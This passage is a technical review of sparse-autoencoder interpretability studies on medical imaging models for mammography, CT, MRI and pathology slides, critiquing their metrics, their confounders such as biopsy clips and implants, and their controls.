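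None of these features detects lesions reliably. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on radiologists' boxes from the same collection, and it reached 0.58 for masses at the stricter threshold of 0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since neither Nakka's SAE nor the classifiers were trained with any location information.

The scores also don't fit Nakka's description of the maps. Based on the example images, Nakka says that seven of the ten calcification features are strongly active within the marked region, while the mass features match poorly. Yet the mass features have the higher average precision. The examples may be unrepresentative, or the measure may penalize small findings more. Five percent of the grid is about 70 patches. If those patches form one block around a calcification that fills four patches, the IoU is 4/70, or about 0.06. The box would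 count as wrong even though the active patches covered the calcification.

### Is feature 15699 a confounder?

In the fine-tuned calcification classifier, the top feature for images with calcifications is feature 13867, which became much more active on those images after fine-tuning. Feature 15699 apparently comes second, with an average precision of just 0.007. It is active on the background of images with and without calcifications, in both the pretrained and fine-tuned classifiers. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on confounding features.

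A high rank is weak evidence for that, because averaging over all patches favors features that are always on. Suppose a background feature has a strength of 0.5 on 700 of the 1,392 patches in every image. A calcification feature has a strength of 5, but only on four patches, and only in images with a calcification. In those images, their average strengths are

$$\frac{700 \times 0.5}{1392} \approx 0.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 \times 5}{1392} \approx 0.014$$

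The background feature ranks far higher, even though it doesn't help tell the two classes apart. Ranking by the difference between the classes would give it a score of zero and put the calcification feature first.

The deletion test doesn't settle the question either. Nakka deleted features in groups, and every group for this classifier included feature 13867 because it ranks first. Losing that feature alone could explain the entire fall in AUROC.

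In fact, a feature that is equally active in every image probably can't affect AUROC at all. Networks of this design normally average their patch embeddings before applying the classifier's weights w. If this one does too, its score for an image is

$$s = b + \sum_i \bar z_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

where z̄_i is the feature's average strength in that image, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant. A feature with the same average strength in every image adds the same amount to every score. Deleting it leaves the images in the same order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

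The feature may simply help the SAE reconstruct what most patches have in common. Learned offsets could do this instead, but Nakka's published formula has none. If the trained SAE also lacks them, some features probably have to be active nearly all the time.

Feature 15699 may still matter. Larger breasts leave less background in the image, so the average strength of a background feature partly measures breast size, which might differ between patients with and without calcifications. A simple first test would be to delete only 15699, and a second would be to check whether its strength predicts the classifier's errors.

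Skin markers are a clearer example of a confounder in mammography. Staff place a small triangle, visible on X-rays, over a lump they can feel. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, estimated that these triangles appear in 8% of images with a benign or suspicious result, compared with 1% of normal images. They also found that a screening classifier systematically gave a positive result for images with triangles. Like a chest drain, the marker accompanies the finding and seems to influence the model's answer. Nakka's results don't show either for feature 15699.

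### One SAE for four classifiers

Nakka concludes that fine-tuning makes the features more useful, because they separate the two classes more clearly and match the radiologists' boxes better. But Nakka trained only one SAE, on embeddings from the fine-tuned calcification classifier. An SAE learns directions that suit the embeddings it is trained on, so this one may lack directions that the pretrained encoder uses to represent calcifications.

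The pretrained embeddings contain information about calcifications. *Mammo-CLIP* (Ghosh, 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a linear probe on these embeddings, close to the 0.98 after fine-tuning. The pretrained model's low localization scores may therefore be due more to a poor choice of dictionary or ranking than to a poor representation.

The mass results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The SAE wasn't trained on embeddings from the fine-tuned mass classifier either, yet its best feature scored 0.316 with that classifier and only 0.053 with the pretrained model. Fine-tuning may have made masses easier to localize. To find out how much, researchers could train one SAE on embeddings from all the models, or a separate SAE for each.

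Even if fine-tuning separates the classes more clearly, it may discard clinical detail. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) matched individual neurons in Mammo-CLIP, rather than SAE features, to a list of 763 concepts. After fine-tuning for suspicious calcifications, the last layer matched seven concepts for the form of calcifications, up from four. The additions were mostly benign types, such as eggshell and skin calcifications. The fine-tuned model no longer matched "amorphous calcification", a type that can indicate cancer. These labels are rough, though, and the researchers warn that a neuron may match little more than the word "calcification".

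### Explaining risk scores with Mammo-FM

Mammo-FM is a larger foundation model, trained on 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients at four US institutions. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues used its image encoder to predict a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. They trained their main predictor to reproduce the scores of MIRAI, an established risk model. On patients from Boston, the new predictor had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.87 for MIRAI. Explaining the new predictor's scores does not necessarily explain MIRAI's, because MIRAI may reach similar scores in another way.

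The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on about 1.2 million patch embeddings. At 48 × 29 patches per image, only about 860 images would supply that many, so the SAE may have had few examples of rarer findings. Its reconstructions preserved most of the information about common findings, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.77 for masses and staying at 0.95 for calcifications.

They then ranked the features by Shapley value, a measure of how much each one contributes to the risk score. Imagine starting with every feature switched off and turning them on one at a time in random order. When feature i's turn comes, the predicted risk r changes by some amount. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

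$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - r(S_{\pi,i}) \,\big]$$

Here π is an order in which features are turned on, and S_{π,i} is the set of features already on just before feature i is turned on. An exact calculation would involve too many combinations, so the researchers averaged over 100 random orders.

The Shapley calculation can detect contributions that deleting one feature would miss. Suppose two features respond to the same mass, and either one is enough to raise the predicted risk from 10% to 30%. Deleting one changes nothing, because the other is still there. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added first raises the risk by 20 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 10. A feature that never affects the risk score gets zero, however active it is. This makes the ranking much better suited to explaining a prediction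 than Nakka's ranking by average strength.

Most of the Shapley calculation uses embeddings with thousands of features switched off at random, which no real mammogram would produce. The calculation also averages over 100 orders, so the standard error of each Shapley value is a tenth of the standard deviation of the changes being averaged. An error of that size could reorder features with similar values, and the paper doesn't report how stable the ranking is.

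### What "causal" means here

Ghosh and colleagues say their method identifies the features "most causally linked to breast cancer risk". Switching a feature on or off can show what affects the risk score that the model computes from the SAE's reconstruction, but not what causes cancer.

A biopsy clip is a tiny marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a tissue sample. In the Boston data, 11.4% of the examinations of patients who developed cancer recorded a previous biopsy, compared with 4.3% of all examinations. A model could therefore improve its predictions by giving a higher risk when it detects a clip. A clip feature could then have a large Shapley value, even though removing the clip wouldn't make the patient any less likely to develop cancer.

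MIRAI's encoder does seem to represent such markers. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped the encoder's patch embeddings with a form of k-means clustering, without an SAE, then fitted a regression that predicts five-year risk from how much of each image falls into each cluster. Biopsy clips or skin markers dominated two of the highest-weighted clusters. The researchers suggest these markers may stand for a patient's medical history. The Mammo-FM predictor could have inherited the same pattern by learning from MIRAI's scores.

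Ghosh and colleagues also call their method of describing a feature in words "causal". They delete the feature and find the sentence in the patient's report whose similarity to the image drops the most. In their main example, the feature was active on a mass in the left breast, and the method selected a sentence about the need for more imaging of this mass. This agreement between the map and the sentence is encouraging.

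But this deletion measures an effect on the match between image and text, and doesn't involve the risk score. It also selects a sentence even when none fits, for example when the feature responds to a clip that the report doesn't mention. The Boston reports average 32 words, so there are few sentences to choose from.

For many patients, the report can't explain a high risk score. Of the 1,041 examinations in the Boston data from patients who developed cancer within five years, radiologists had read 620 (60%) as negative. A risk model could be especially valuable for these patients, but their reports are unlikely to describe a suspicious finding.

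The evidence for the explanations consists of a few examples. A stronger test would mix sentences from other patients' reports with the real ones and count how often the method chose an accurate description. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen features would also show how often a plausible sentence appears by chance.

### How implants affect mammograms

A breast implant shows up on a mammogram as a large, high-contrast shape that hides some of the breast tissue and distorts the rest. *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment* (Ishwar, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that implants can reduce mammography's sensitivity by up to 30%. Radiographers can take extra views with the implant pushed out of the way, but part of it often remains visible.

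Implants also make AI models less accurate. The screening classifier that Schueppert and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.86 overall but only 0.72 on images with implants, where it produced many false alarms. The accuracy of a second model, which assessed breast density, fell from 80% to 67%. Implants were slightly less common among images with a benign or suspicious result (2%) than among normal ones (3%), so the false alarms are unlikely to come from a learned association between implants and disease. Implants can apparently cause errors by changing how the image looks, even when they are not a confounder.

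Ishwar and colleagues compared several ways of detecting implants automatically, using 6,000 mammograms from Emory University, half of which showed an implant. In two of the methods, a standard classifier called a support vector machine (SVM) was trained on embeddings from an unchanged foundation model. On about 1,000 test images, the AUROC was 0.9989 with Mammo-CLIP and 0.9986 with Rad-DINO, the encoder behind SAE-Rad, even though Rad-DINO's training data contained chest X-rays and no mammograms. A small network with about 155,000 parameters reached 0.993, which suggests that the task is fairly easy.

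Labels based on scanner metadata and clinical records were wrong for about 23% of the images, so the researchers had to check the images by eye. A hospital that relied on its records to exclude patients with implants from an AI system could miss many of them.

Implants are much rarer in ordinary screening than in this test set. Ishwar and colleagues cite a prevalence of 2–3% in European screening programs. At 2.5%, the Mammo-CLIP detector's sensitivity of 97.2% and specificity of 99.8% would mean about 243 correct detections and 20 false alarms per 10,000 images. That would be useful in practice if the detector works as well at other hospitals, but all the images in the study came from one institution. Errors were most frequent in very dense breasts.

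### Detecting an implant and finding an implant feature

The SVM results show that the embeddings contain the information needed to detect implants, but not that an SAE would give implants their own feature. The SVM had 4,000 labeled training images and could combine all 512 numbers in Mammo-CLIP's embedding in whatever way best separated the two groups. An SAE gets no labels, so it might learn one implant feature, several for different views, or one that merges implants with signs of earlier surgery. Implants are so large that ignoring them should noticeably increase the reconstruction error, so at least some features would probably respond to them.

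Neither of the mammography SAE studies reports a feature for breast implants. SAEs can learn features for implanted hardware without labels. Abdulaal and colleagues found one for orthopedic rods and screws in chest X-rays, but their examples don't include breast implants.

The closest result in mammography is for neuron 451 in Mammo-CLIP's last layer, which is part of the original network, not an SAE. Salahuddin and colleagues tested it on 84 images, 42 of which showed implants. Four of the five images that activated it most had an implant. A neuron unrelated to implants would do at least that well by chance about 18% of the time, and this neuron was picked as an example from a whole layer. Four of its five best-matching concepts mentioned implants, but one of these was "peri-implant fluid", which isn't visible on a mammogram. The neuron may well respond to implants, but the evidence is weak.

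The Emory images would allow a much better search. Researchers could run a mammography SAE on them and look for features that are active only where an implant is visible. According to Ishwar and colleagues, some of the images without a visible implant come from women whose implant was pushed completely out of view. These images would help show whether a feature responds to the implant itself or to something else about the patient. Researchers could then delete the feature inside a screening model and see whether the false alarms go away.

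## CT and MRI: anatomy, an untrained control and simpler methods

CT and MRI scans record the body in three dimensions, usually as a stack of slices, whereas X-rays and mammograms flatten it into a single picture. Wesp, Holland and colleagues applied SAEs to slices from all over the body in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (March 2026). They also trained SAEs on the embeddings of an untrained network with random weights. This control shows which results depend on a trained model.

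Other researchers then worked with whole scans, and one group picked out positions in the original embedding for each finding without training an SAE.

### Three encoders and 909,873 slices

The images came from TotalSegmentator, a public collection of 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans from ten institutions. Wesp and colleagues cut the scans into 909,873 slices, each labeled with the organs it shows. They held back all the scans from three institutions for testing, so an SAE couldn't do well just by learning patterns specific to the institutions it was trained on.

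Three networks turned the slices into embeddings. BiomedParse, a medical model trained to outline structures named in text, produces 1,536 numbers per slice. DINOv3, a general image model, produces 1,024. The third network was BiomedParse with random weights instead of its trained ones.

The researchers used Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK, and most of the best ones had nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. They report trying 96 settings per encoder, but the four sets of dictionary sizes and eight sparsity patterns they list give only 32 combinations, so 96 may be the total for all three encoders.

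### Scoring features by organ

Wesp and colleagues scored how monosemantic a feature is from the organs in the ten images that activate it most:

$$M(f) = C(f) \times S(f)$$

C is coherence, which measures whether the ten images show the same organs. It is the number of organs two images share divided by the number that appear in either one, averaged over all pairs and adjusted for the overlap expected by chance. S is specificity, which is higher when fewer different organs appear. It is computed from the entropy of the organ labels, much like the MedSAE score.

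This invented example has three images per feature and 16 possible organs. The paper doesn't give the exact adjustment for chance, so the example assumes that two random images overlap by 0.2 and rescales coherence so that 0.2 becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

| Feature | Organs in its top three images | C | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brain only, in all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Left kidney and spleen in all three, plus the stomach in one | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
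| C | The same eight abdominal organs in all three | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | Brain; left kidney and spleen; heart | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For feature B, the overlaps between pairs are 1, 2/3 and 2/3, which average 0.78. After adjustment, this is (0.78 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The feature's seven organ labels have an entropy of 1.45 bits out of a possible 4, so its specificity is 1 − 1.45/4 = 0.64.

Feature D is polysemantic and rightly scores zero. But feature C might respond only to the liver and still score low, because slices through the liver show many other organs as well. Feature A might respond to any bright oval shape and would still get a perfect score if its top images all happened to show heads. The score therefore favors features for parts of the body with few labeled organs. It also can't measure how well a feature detects a disease, because the only labels it uses are organs.

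Neighboring slices may raise the scores too. The average scan supplies nearly 500 images, so a feature's ten strongest activations could all come from slices of one patient, a few millimeters apart. These slices would show almost the same organs whatever the feature responded to. The researchers don't mention limiting each patient to one image.

### The untrained network

The untrained network helps with this problem because it also represents neighboring slices similarly. Each monosemanticity value below is the average for the ten best features in an SAE, and the ranges cover all the settings the researchers tried.

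| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the SAE | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Monosemanticity, best ten features | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

An SAE reconstructed the untrained network's embeddings about as well as those from the trained networks, and sometimes better than DINOv3's. This is probably because an untrained network still gives similar images similar embeddings, which provides strong patterns for an SAE to use.

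The difference appeared in classification, where linear probes on the full embeddings averaged an AUROC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3, but only 0.606 to 0.651 for the untrained network. The project's public code, pwesp's *SAIL*, lists five kinds of task: identifying CT or MRI, slice orientation, the patient's sex, the patient's age group, and which organs are present. The untrained network beat chance because some image information, such as the overall brightness and outline of the body, can survive random processing.

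Abdulaal and colleagues had already found that better reconstruction didn't lead to better chest X-ray reports. The untrained control is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features, since an SAE can explain over 90% of the variance in embeddings that contain very little useful information.

The untrained network's monosemanticity scores fall well below those of DINOv3, but their range overlaps with that of BiomedParse, although Wesp and colleagues say they fall well below both. With poorly chosen settings, the ten best SAE features from BiomedParse, a trained medical model, were no more coherent than the ten best from random weights.

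However, this control tests the encoder, not the SAE, because the trained networks would also beat the untrained one with linear probes alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite control, in which a random SAE on a trained image model did not always differ sharply from a trained SAE.

### General and medical encoders

DINOv3's best features scored much higher than BiomedParse's, even though BiomedParse was made for medical images. Wesp and colleagues suggest that a rich representation matters more than training on medical data.

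Two models are too few to establish that. They also differ in architecture and in what their developers trained them to do. A model trained to outline organs may keep several organs in one embedding because it must be able to outline any of them. This would lower the monosemanticity score even if the embedding were very useful. The two encoders performed almost equally on the classification tasks.

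Other evidence does suggest that general encoders work well on medical scans. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv3, without retraining it, on X-rays, CT, MRI, endoscopy and several other image types. It outperformed medical models such as BiomedCLIP and CT-Net on several tasks, although its developers had trained it on ordinary images. It did worse on tissue slides, electron microscopy and PET, which look least like ordinary photographs. Larger versions were not reliably better.

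TotalSegmentator is a favorable test for a general model because, as Wesp and colleagues note, it covers normal anatomy and excludes pathological cases. A model can tell a head from an abdomen by their large shapes, but finding a small tumor in a liver may depend on slight differences in texture that it wouldn't learn from ordinary photographs. DINOv3's lead could therefore disappear on a dataset of diseases.

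Only the study's DINOv3 results can support the idea that anatomy emerges without labels, because BiomedParse was trained on labeled outlines of anatomical structures.

### "87.8% of performance" from ten features

According to the abstract, ten features recover up to 87.8% of downstream performance. This figure is for BiomedParse, and the researchers call it a share of the full embedding's AUROC. If they divided one AUROC by the other, the ten features had an AUROC of about 0.80 (0.878 × the full embedding's 0.907).

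Dividing AUROCs makes any classifier look good, because guessing already scores 0.5. It's fairer to ask how much of the improvement over guessing remains:

$$\frac{0.796 - 0.5}{0.907 - 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

The table gives both calculations for BiomedParse. The AUROCs in the second and third rows are worked out from the published percentages.

| | AUROC | Share of full AUROC | Share of gain over chance |
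|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 0.907 | 100% | 100% |
| Selected SAE | 0.818 | 90.2% | 78% |
| Ten SAE features | 0.796 | 87.8% | 73% |
| Untrained network | 0.606–0.651 | 67–72% | 26–37% |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 55% | 0% |

The abstract measures recovered performance as a percentage of the full AUROC. On this measure, an untrained network recovers about 70% and random guessing recovers 55%. For DINOv3, ten features recovered 82.4%, an AUROC of about 0.75, which is 61% of the full gain over chance.

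Seventy-three percent from ten features is still a good result, and it means someone could inspect most of what a simple classifier uses. The second row is less encouraging, because even the SAE that the researchers chose as best lost more than a fifth of the gain over chance, apparently with all of its features available. The information it left out accounted for little of the variance but mattered for the tasks. A hospital that replaced the embedding with SAE features would lose accuracy in exchange for features it could read.

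### Names, fingerprints and one query

Wesp and colleagues named the 250 features with the highest monosemanticity scores for each encoder. For each feature, they took the 20 images that activated it most and chose five that differed from one another. They gave these five to the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, along with metadata about the scan type, orientation, anatomy and patient, and the model described what the images had in common.

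A second copy of MedGemma received the same five images and five descriptions, one written for this feature and four for others, and ranked the descriptions by how well they fit the images. It ranked the right description first for 170 of DINOv3's 250 features (68%) and 141 of BiomedParse's (56%), compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The judge's task is easier than a detection test because it involves no new images, and it shows only that the description fits the images it came from. Suppose someone picked five images of knees without using an SAE, and MedGemma wrote "MRI of the knee". The judge would almost certainly choose that description over four about the chest and the head. A high score can therefore mean that MedGemma describes scans well, regardless of what the feature responds to. The researchers left the untrained network out of this test because it lacks semantic structure,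 but including it would have shown how often descriptions of meaningless features pass the test.

No radiologist checked the names. For nearly a third of DINOv3's features, the judge preferred a description of a different feature, even though the 250 features were the best of thousands. In some of these cases, the two features may have been almost identical.

The researchers also searched for similar images by comparing only each image's few strongest features. They scored the results by the cosine similarity between the full embeddings of the query image and the retrieved images. With five features, BiomedParse scored 0.954, compared with 0.976 when the search used the whole embedding. DINOv3 scored 0.831, compared with 0.895.

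With BiomedParse, a fingerprint of a single feature scored 0.929, even though it can't rank images that share the same top feature, since they all match it perfectly. Either one feature narrows the search very well, or most BiomedParse embeddings are already similar. The similarity between two images chosen at random would help show which, but that figure is missing.

In the last demonstration, a language model chose features to match a written request for axial CT images of the abdomen in an elderly patient. DINOv3's features retrieved the right kind of image, while BiomedParse's retrieved chest images. Wesp and colleagues tried only this one request and acknowledge that the system did not reliably handle the patient's age.

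### Names from a medical vocabulary

A slice shows only part of an organ, so many findings are easier to study in a whole scan. *MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) used Merlin, a model trained on abdominal CT scans and their reports. Merlin converts an entire scan into one embedding, and its text encoder places words in the same space. *MEDCONCEPT* trained a separate L1-penalized SAE on the scan embeddings from each of two datasets.

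They named the features without looking at images or reports. First, they collected abdominal terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large public database of medical vocabulary, and had ChatGPT add synonyms. They then compared each feature's direction d with the text embedding e of every term, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d, e) = \frac{d \cdot e}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert}$$

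The feature takes the name of the closest term. This takes little compute and avoids one problem with SAE-Rad and MedSAE, where a feature could be named after something that merely appeared in its top 10 or 15 images.

But the closest term can be a poor match. For example, a feature might have a similarity of 0.21 to "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen), 0.20 to "pleural effusion" and 0.05 to "gallstone". It would be named "ascites", although "pleural effusion" fits almost equally well. Another feature might respond to the thickness of the scan's slices, which isn't in the vocabulary. If its closest term were "splenic cyst", it would get that name even with a similarity of only 0.06. The published method sets no minimum similarity, so every feature gets a name.

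To check the names, Haque and colleagues had MedGemma compare those of each scan's most active features with the radiologist's report and label each name aligned, unaligned or uncertain. On MerlinPlus, a collection of 25,494 scans, the median share of aligned names among the top 25 was about 30% to 35%. On AbdomenAtlas 3.0, which has 9,262 scans from 17 public datasets, the median was below 10%, and more than 80% of the names were unaligned.

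These are low scores for a tool meant to let doctors inspect a model. Haque and colleagues attribute the difference in scores between the datasets to the reports, which leave out many normal and minor findings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reports are the only evidence that any of the names are right. Merlin may also represent scans from unfamiliar hospitals less well.

It's also unclear whether eight out of 25 is better than chance. Some terms, such as those for common organs, would fit nearly any abdominal report. The researchers could have compared each scan's names with another patient's report, or shuffled the names among the features. If the aligned share had stayed near 0.3, the names would not be specific to the individual patient. They instead varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers and found that the scores hardly changed, which shows that the judge is consistent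 but not that the names are accurate.

### Ten channels without an SAE

*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual numbers in the original embedding, called channels, already correspond to findings. Most of the experiments used Pillar-0, a chest CT model whose embedding has 1,152 channels.

For each finding, they calculated the AUROC of every channel on its own, using 600 scans with known labels. They kept the ten highest-scoring channels and combined them using the difference between the average values for scans with and without the finding:

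$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{present}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{present}} - \mu_{\text{absent}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot x$$

Here x contains the scan's values on the ten channels. Suppose there were only two channels, and scans with an effusion averaged (3, 2) while scans without one averaged (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length one. A new scan with values (2.5, 1) scores 2.68. The two averages score 3.58 and 1.34, so the new scan is slightly closer to the effusion group.

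The researchers call the method training-free because it leaves the encoder unchanged and computes only averages. It still needs labeled scans, though. Besides the 600 scans, they used another 800 to decide how many channels to keep.

These are the average AUROCs for 18 findings on 1,564 test scans from CT-RATE, a public chest CT collection:

| Method | Labeled scans used to fit it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
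| Text prompts | None | 0.682 |
| Best channel | 600 | 0.752 |
| Best ten channels | 600 | 0.798 |
| Best 50 channels | 600 | 0.804 |
| All 1,152 channels | 600 | 0.793 |
| Trained linear classifier | About 39,000 | 0.833 |

Ten channels did as well as all 1,152, but only with a simple method that doesn't make the best use of the channels. The trained linear classifier did better, but it also had 65 times as many labels, so it isn't clear how much of its lead came from the extra channels rather than the extra labels.

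The approach also worked on other data. On scans from another institution, ten channels chosen on CT-RATE scored 0.686, compared with 0.683 for all channels. With Merlin and 30 abdominal findings, ten channels per finding reached 0.839. Scores varied a lot between findings. On CT-RATE, the score was 0.928 for pleural effusion but only 0.652 for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach moves up into the chest.

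Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also turned the detections into reports by editing a standard normal report. They removed sentences that conflicted with a detection and added a common sentence for each finding. These reports had an F1 score of 0.549, based on findings extracted by a program, compared with a published 0.184 for CT-CHAT, a model trained to write about CT scans. So a system doesn't need an SAE to base its report, like SAE-Rad's, on a short list of inspectable detections.

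### What deleting the channels shows

The researchers then set each finding's ten channels to zero and measured the effect on all 18 findings. On average, AUROC fell by 0.0060 for the target finding and by 0.00003 for the others. The researchers describe the effect as about 20 times larger on the target, but the ratio of these two averages is 200.

The size of the drop matters more than the ratio. If the classifier had used only those ten channels, setting them to zero would have given every scan the same score and lowered AUROC to 0.5, a loss of about 0.30. The loss was only 0.006, so the classifier must also have used other channels, presumably all 1,152. In that case, its average AUROC fell from about 0.793 to 0.787, and it kept 98% of its advantage over chance without the ten supposedly necessary channels.

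This means the information was available elsewhere in the embedding. The ten channels are enough to detect the finding fairly well, but they aren't necessary. Auditors face the same difficulty with duplicate SAE features. The abstract's statement that the score "collapses" doesn't fit an average loss of 0.006.

The channels aren't monosemantic either. The published lists for calcium in the coronary arteries and in other artery walls share nine of their ten channels, which is reasonable for such similar findings. But the coronary list also shares five channels with hiatal hernia, which has little to do with calcium in the arteries. Both conditions become more common with age, so the shared channels may well represent signs of an older body. Channel 897 is on the lists for both kinds of calcium, an enlarged heart, enlarged lymph nodes and uneven brightness in the lungs.

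A doctor who asked why the model suspected a hiatal hernia would therefore get a list of ten numbers, some of which also go up with heart disease. The method identifies which channels predict a finding but doesn't describe what they represent. An SAE might separate age from the hernia, but only if the scans included enough older patients without a hernia and younger patients with one.

### Age and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI

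In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features directly with a simpler method in brain MRI, where age is a serious confounder. They studied BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain scans, and aimed to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would later develop Alzheimer's disease.

Researchers trained a TopK SAE with 1,536 features on BrainIAC's embeddings, allowing at most 16 features to be active on each scan. At first, all but 23 features were dead. They then added a penalty that encourages similar scans to have similar feature values before the top 16 are selected. The penalty also trains features outside the top 16, and it raised the number of live features to 161.

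Since brains shrink with age, almost any feature related to aging will also correlate with Alzheimer's disease. To correct for this, the researchers calculated partial correlations. If a feature f has a correlation r with diagnosis d, and both also correlate with age a, the adjusted value is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{fd} - r_{fa}\, r_{da}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{fa}^2}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{da}^2}}$$

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.30 with diagnosis and 0.50 with age, and diagnosis and age have a correlation of 0.40 with each other. Adjusting for age reduces the feature's correlation with diagnosis to only 0.13, so most of the apparent link was due to age. In the real data, every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis before this adjustment.

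The 16 features that were active most often predicted Alzheimer's disease with an AUROC of 0.746. These are the comparisons, on 926 patients:

| Input to the classifier | Size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and a genetic risk factor | 3 | 0.643 |
| Full embedding | 768 | 0.687 |
| Principal components | 16 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 16 | 0.737 |
| GeoSAE features | 16 | 0.746 |
| Random live GeoSAE features | 16 | 0.574 |

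The introduction to the paper gives 0.732 for the full embedding instead of 0.687. Either way, the full embedding is a weak baseline. With five-fold cross-validation, each classifier trained on about 740 patients, fewer than the 768 numbers it received for each patient, so it could easily fit accidental patterns. Any method that reduces 768 numbers to 16 would help with that, and principal component analysis did.

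The SAE's AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of principal components. With this many patients, the standard error of a single AUROC is around 0.017. Using the same patients for both methods makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but 0.012 is still weak evidence of a real difference. The random features are also a fairly weak control, since many of them were probably inactive on most scans.

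The better argument for GeoSAE is the good evidence that its features carry over between groups of patients, which few other medical SAE studies have tested. Nerrise and colleagues applied the SAE to 1,266 scans from an Australian study without retraining it, and the features' age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis were similar to those in the original study (r = 0.89). They also found that 11 to 29 features in each layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer. But researchers could calculate the same correlations for principal components or single channels, so this kind of audit doesn't require an SAE.

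### Looking for findings nobody has listed

These studies give little reason to train an SAE to detect a known finding. A few hundred labeled scans and ten channels work reasonably well, and a linear classifier with more labels works better. An SAE could be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The channel method needs examples of each finding, so it can't reveal that a model responds to a scanner table or a hospital's labeling unless someone has already labeled them.

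In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested this use on ordinary photographs. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on DINOv3's patch embeddings, without labels. They then looked for the single feature that best matched each type of object, such as a person or a toilet, in a labeled collection. The average precision of the best matches was 0.224 for the SAE, 0.093 for principal components and 0.031 for k-means clustering. K-means had as many clusters as the SAE had features, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the SAE's advantage over it.

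The SAE's advantage here is much larger than it was in brain MRI because the test was different. Principal components can contain enough information for a classifier even when each one mixes several concepts, but the SAE was clearly better for a person reading features one at a time. Even so, only 26% of the object types had a feature that matched them with a precision of at least 0.3. Beattie and colleagues also tested only whether the features could recover things people already knew about, leaving the discovery of new ones to future work.

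A medical version of this comparison would be easy to run, since the MedConcept and channel studies both used Merlin. For each of the 30 labeled abdominal findings, researchers could compare the best SAE feature with the best single channel. They could then repeat the test with things not on the list, such as contrast dye, surgical clips and the make of the scanner. If the SAE's features matched these more closely than the channels did, that would be a good reason to train an SAE.

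## Tissue slides: cell types, scanners and cancer grades

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory stains each slice, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. In digital pathology, a scanner then converts the glass slide into a whole-slide image. At 0.25 micrometers per pixel, a 20 by 15 mm piece of tissue becomes an image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels.

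Image encoders can't process that many pixels at once, so software cuts the image into tiles and a foundation model produces an embedding for each one. The slide in this example would give about 96,000 tiles of 224 × 224 pixels. A second model combines the embeddings to predict something about the whole slide.

SAE features are easier to check on tissue slides than in radiology. People or software can count the individual cells in a tile, and laboratories can measure which genes are active at each point in the same slice of tissue.

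A feature may activate more strongly in tiles with more immune cells, but that correlation doesn't show that the feature behaves the same way on another hospital's slides or that any diagnosis depends on it. Most of the pathology studies have tested for correlations like this, and few have tested whether a prediction depends on the feature.

### Features that follow cell types

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, studied PLUTO, a foundation model from PathAI that represents each image tile with 384 numbers. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 3,072 features on PLUTO's embeddings of 1.1 million tiles, each 56 micrometers wide.

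They tested the features on slides of breast, lung and prostate cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. PathExplore, another PathAI model, counted five types of cell in each tile. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each feature's strength and each count. These are the highest correlations, with their squares as the share of variation explained:

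| Cell type | Highest correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

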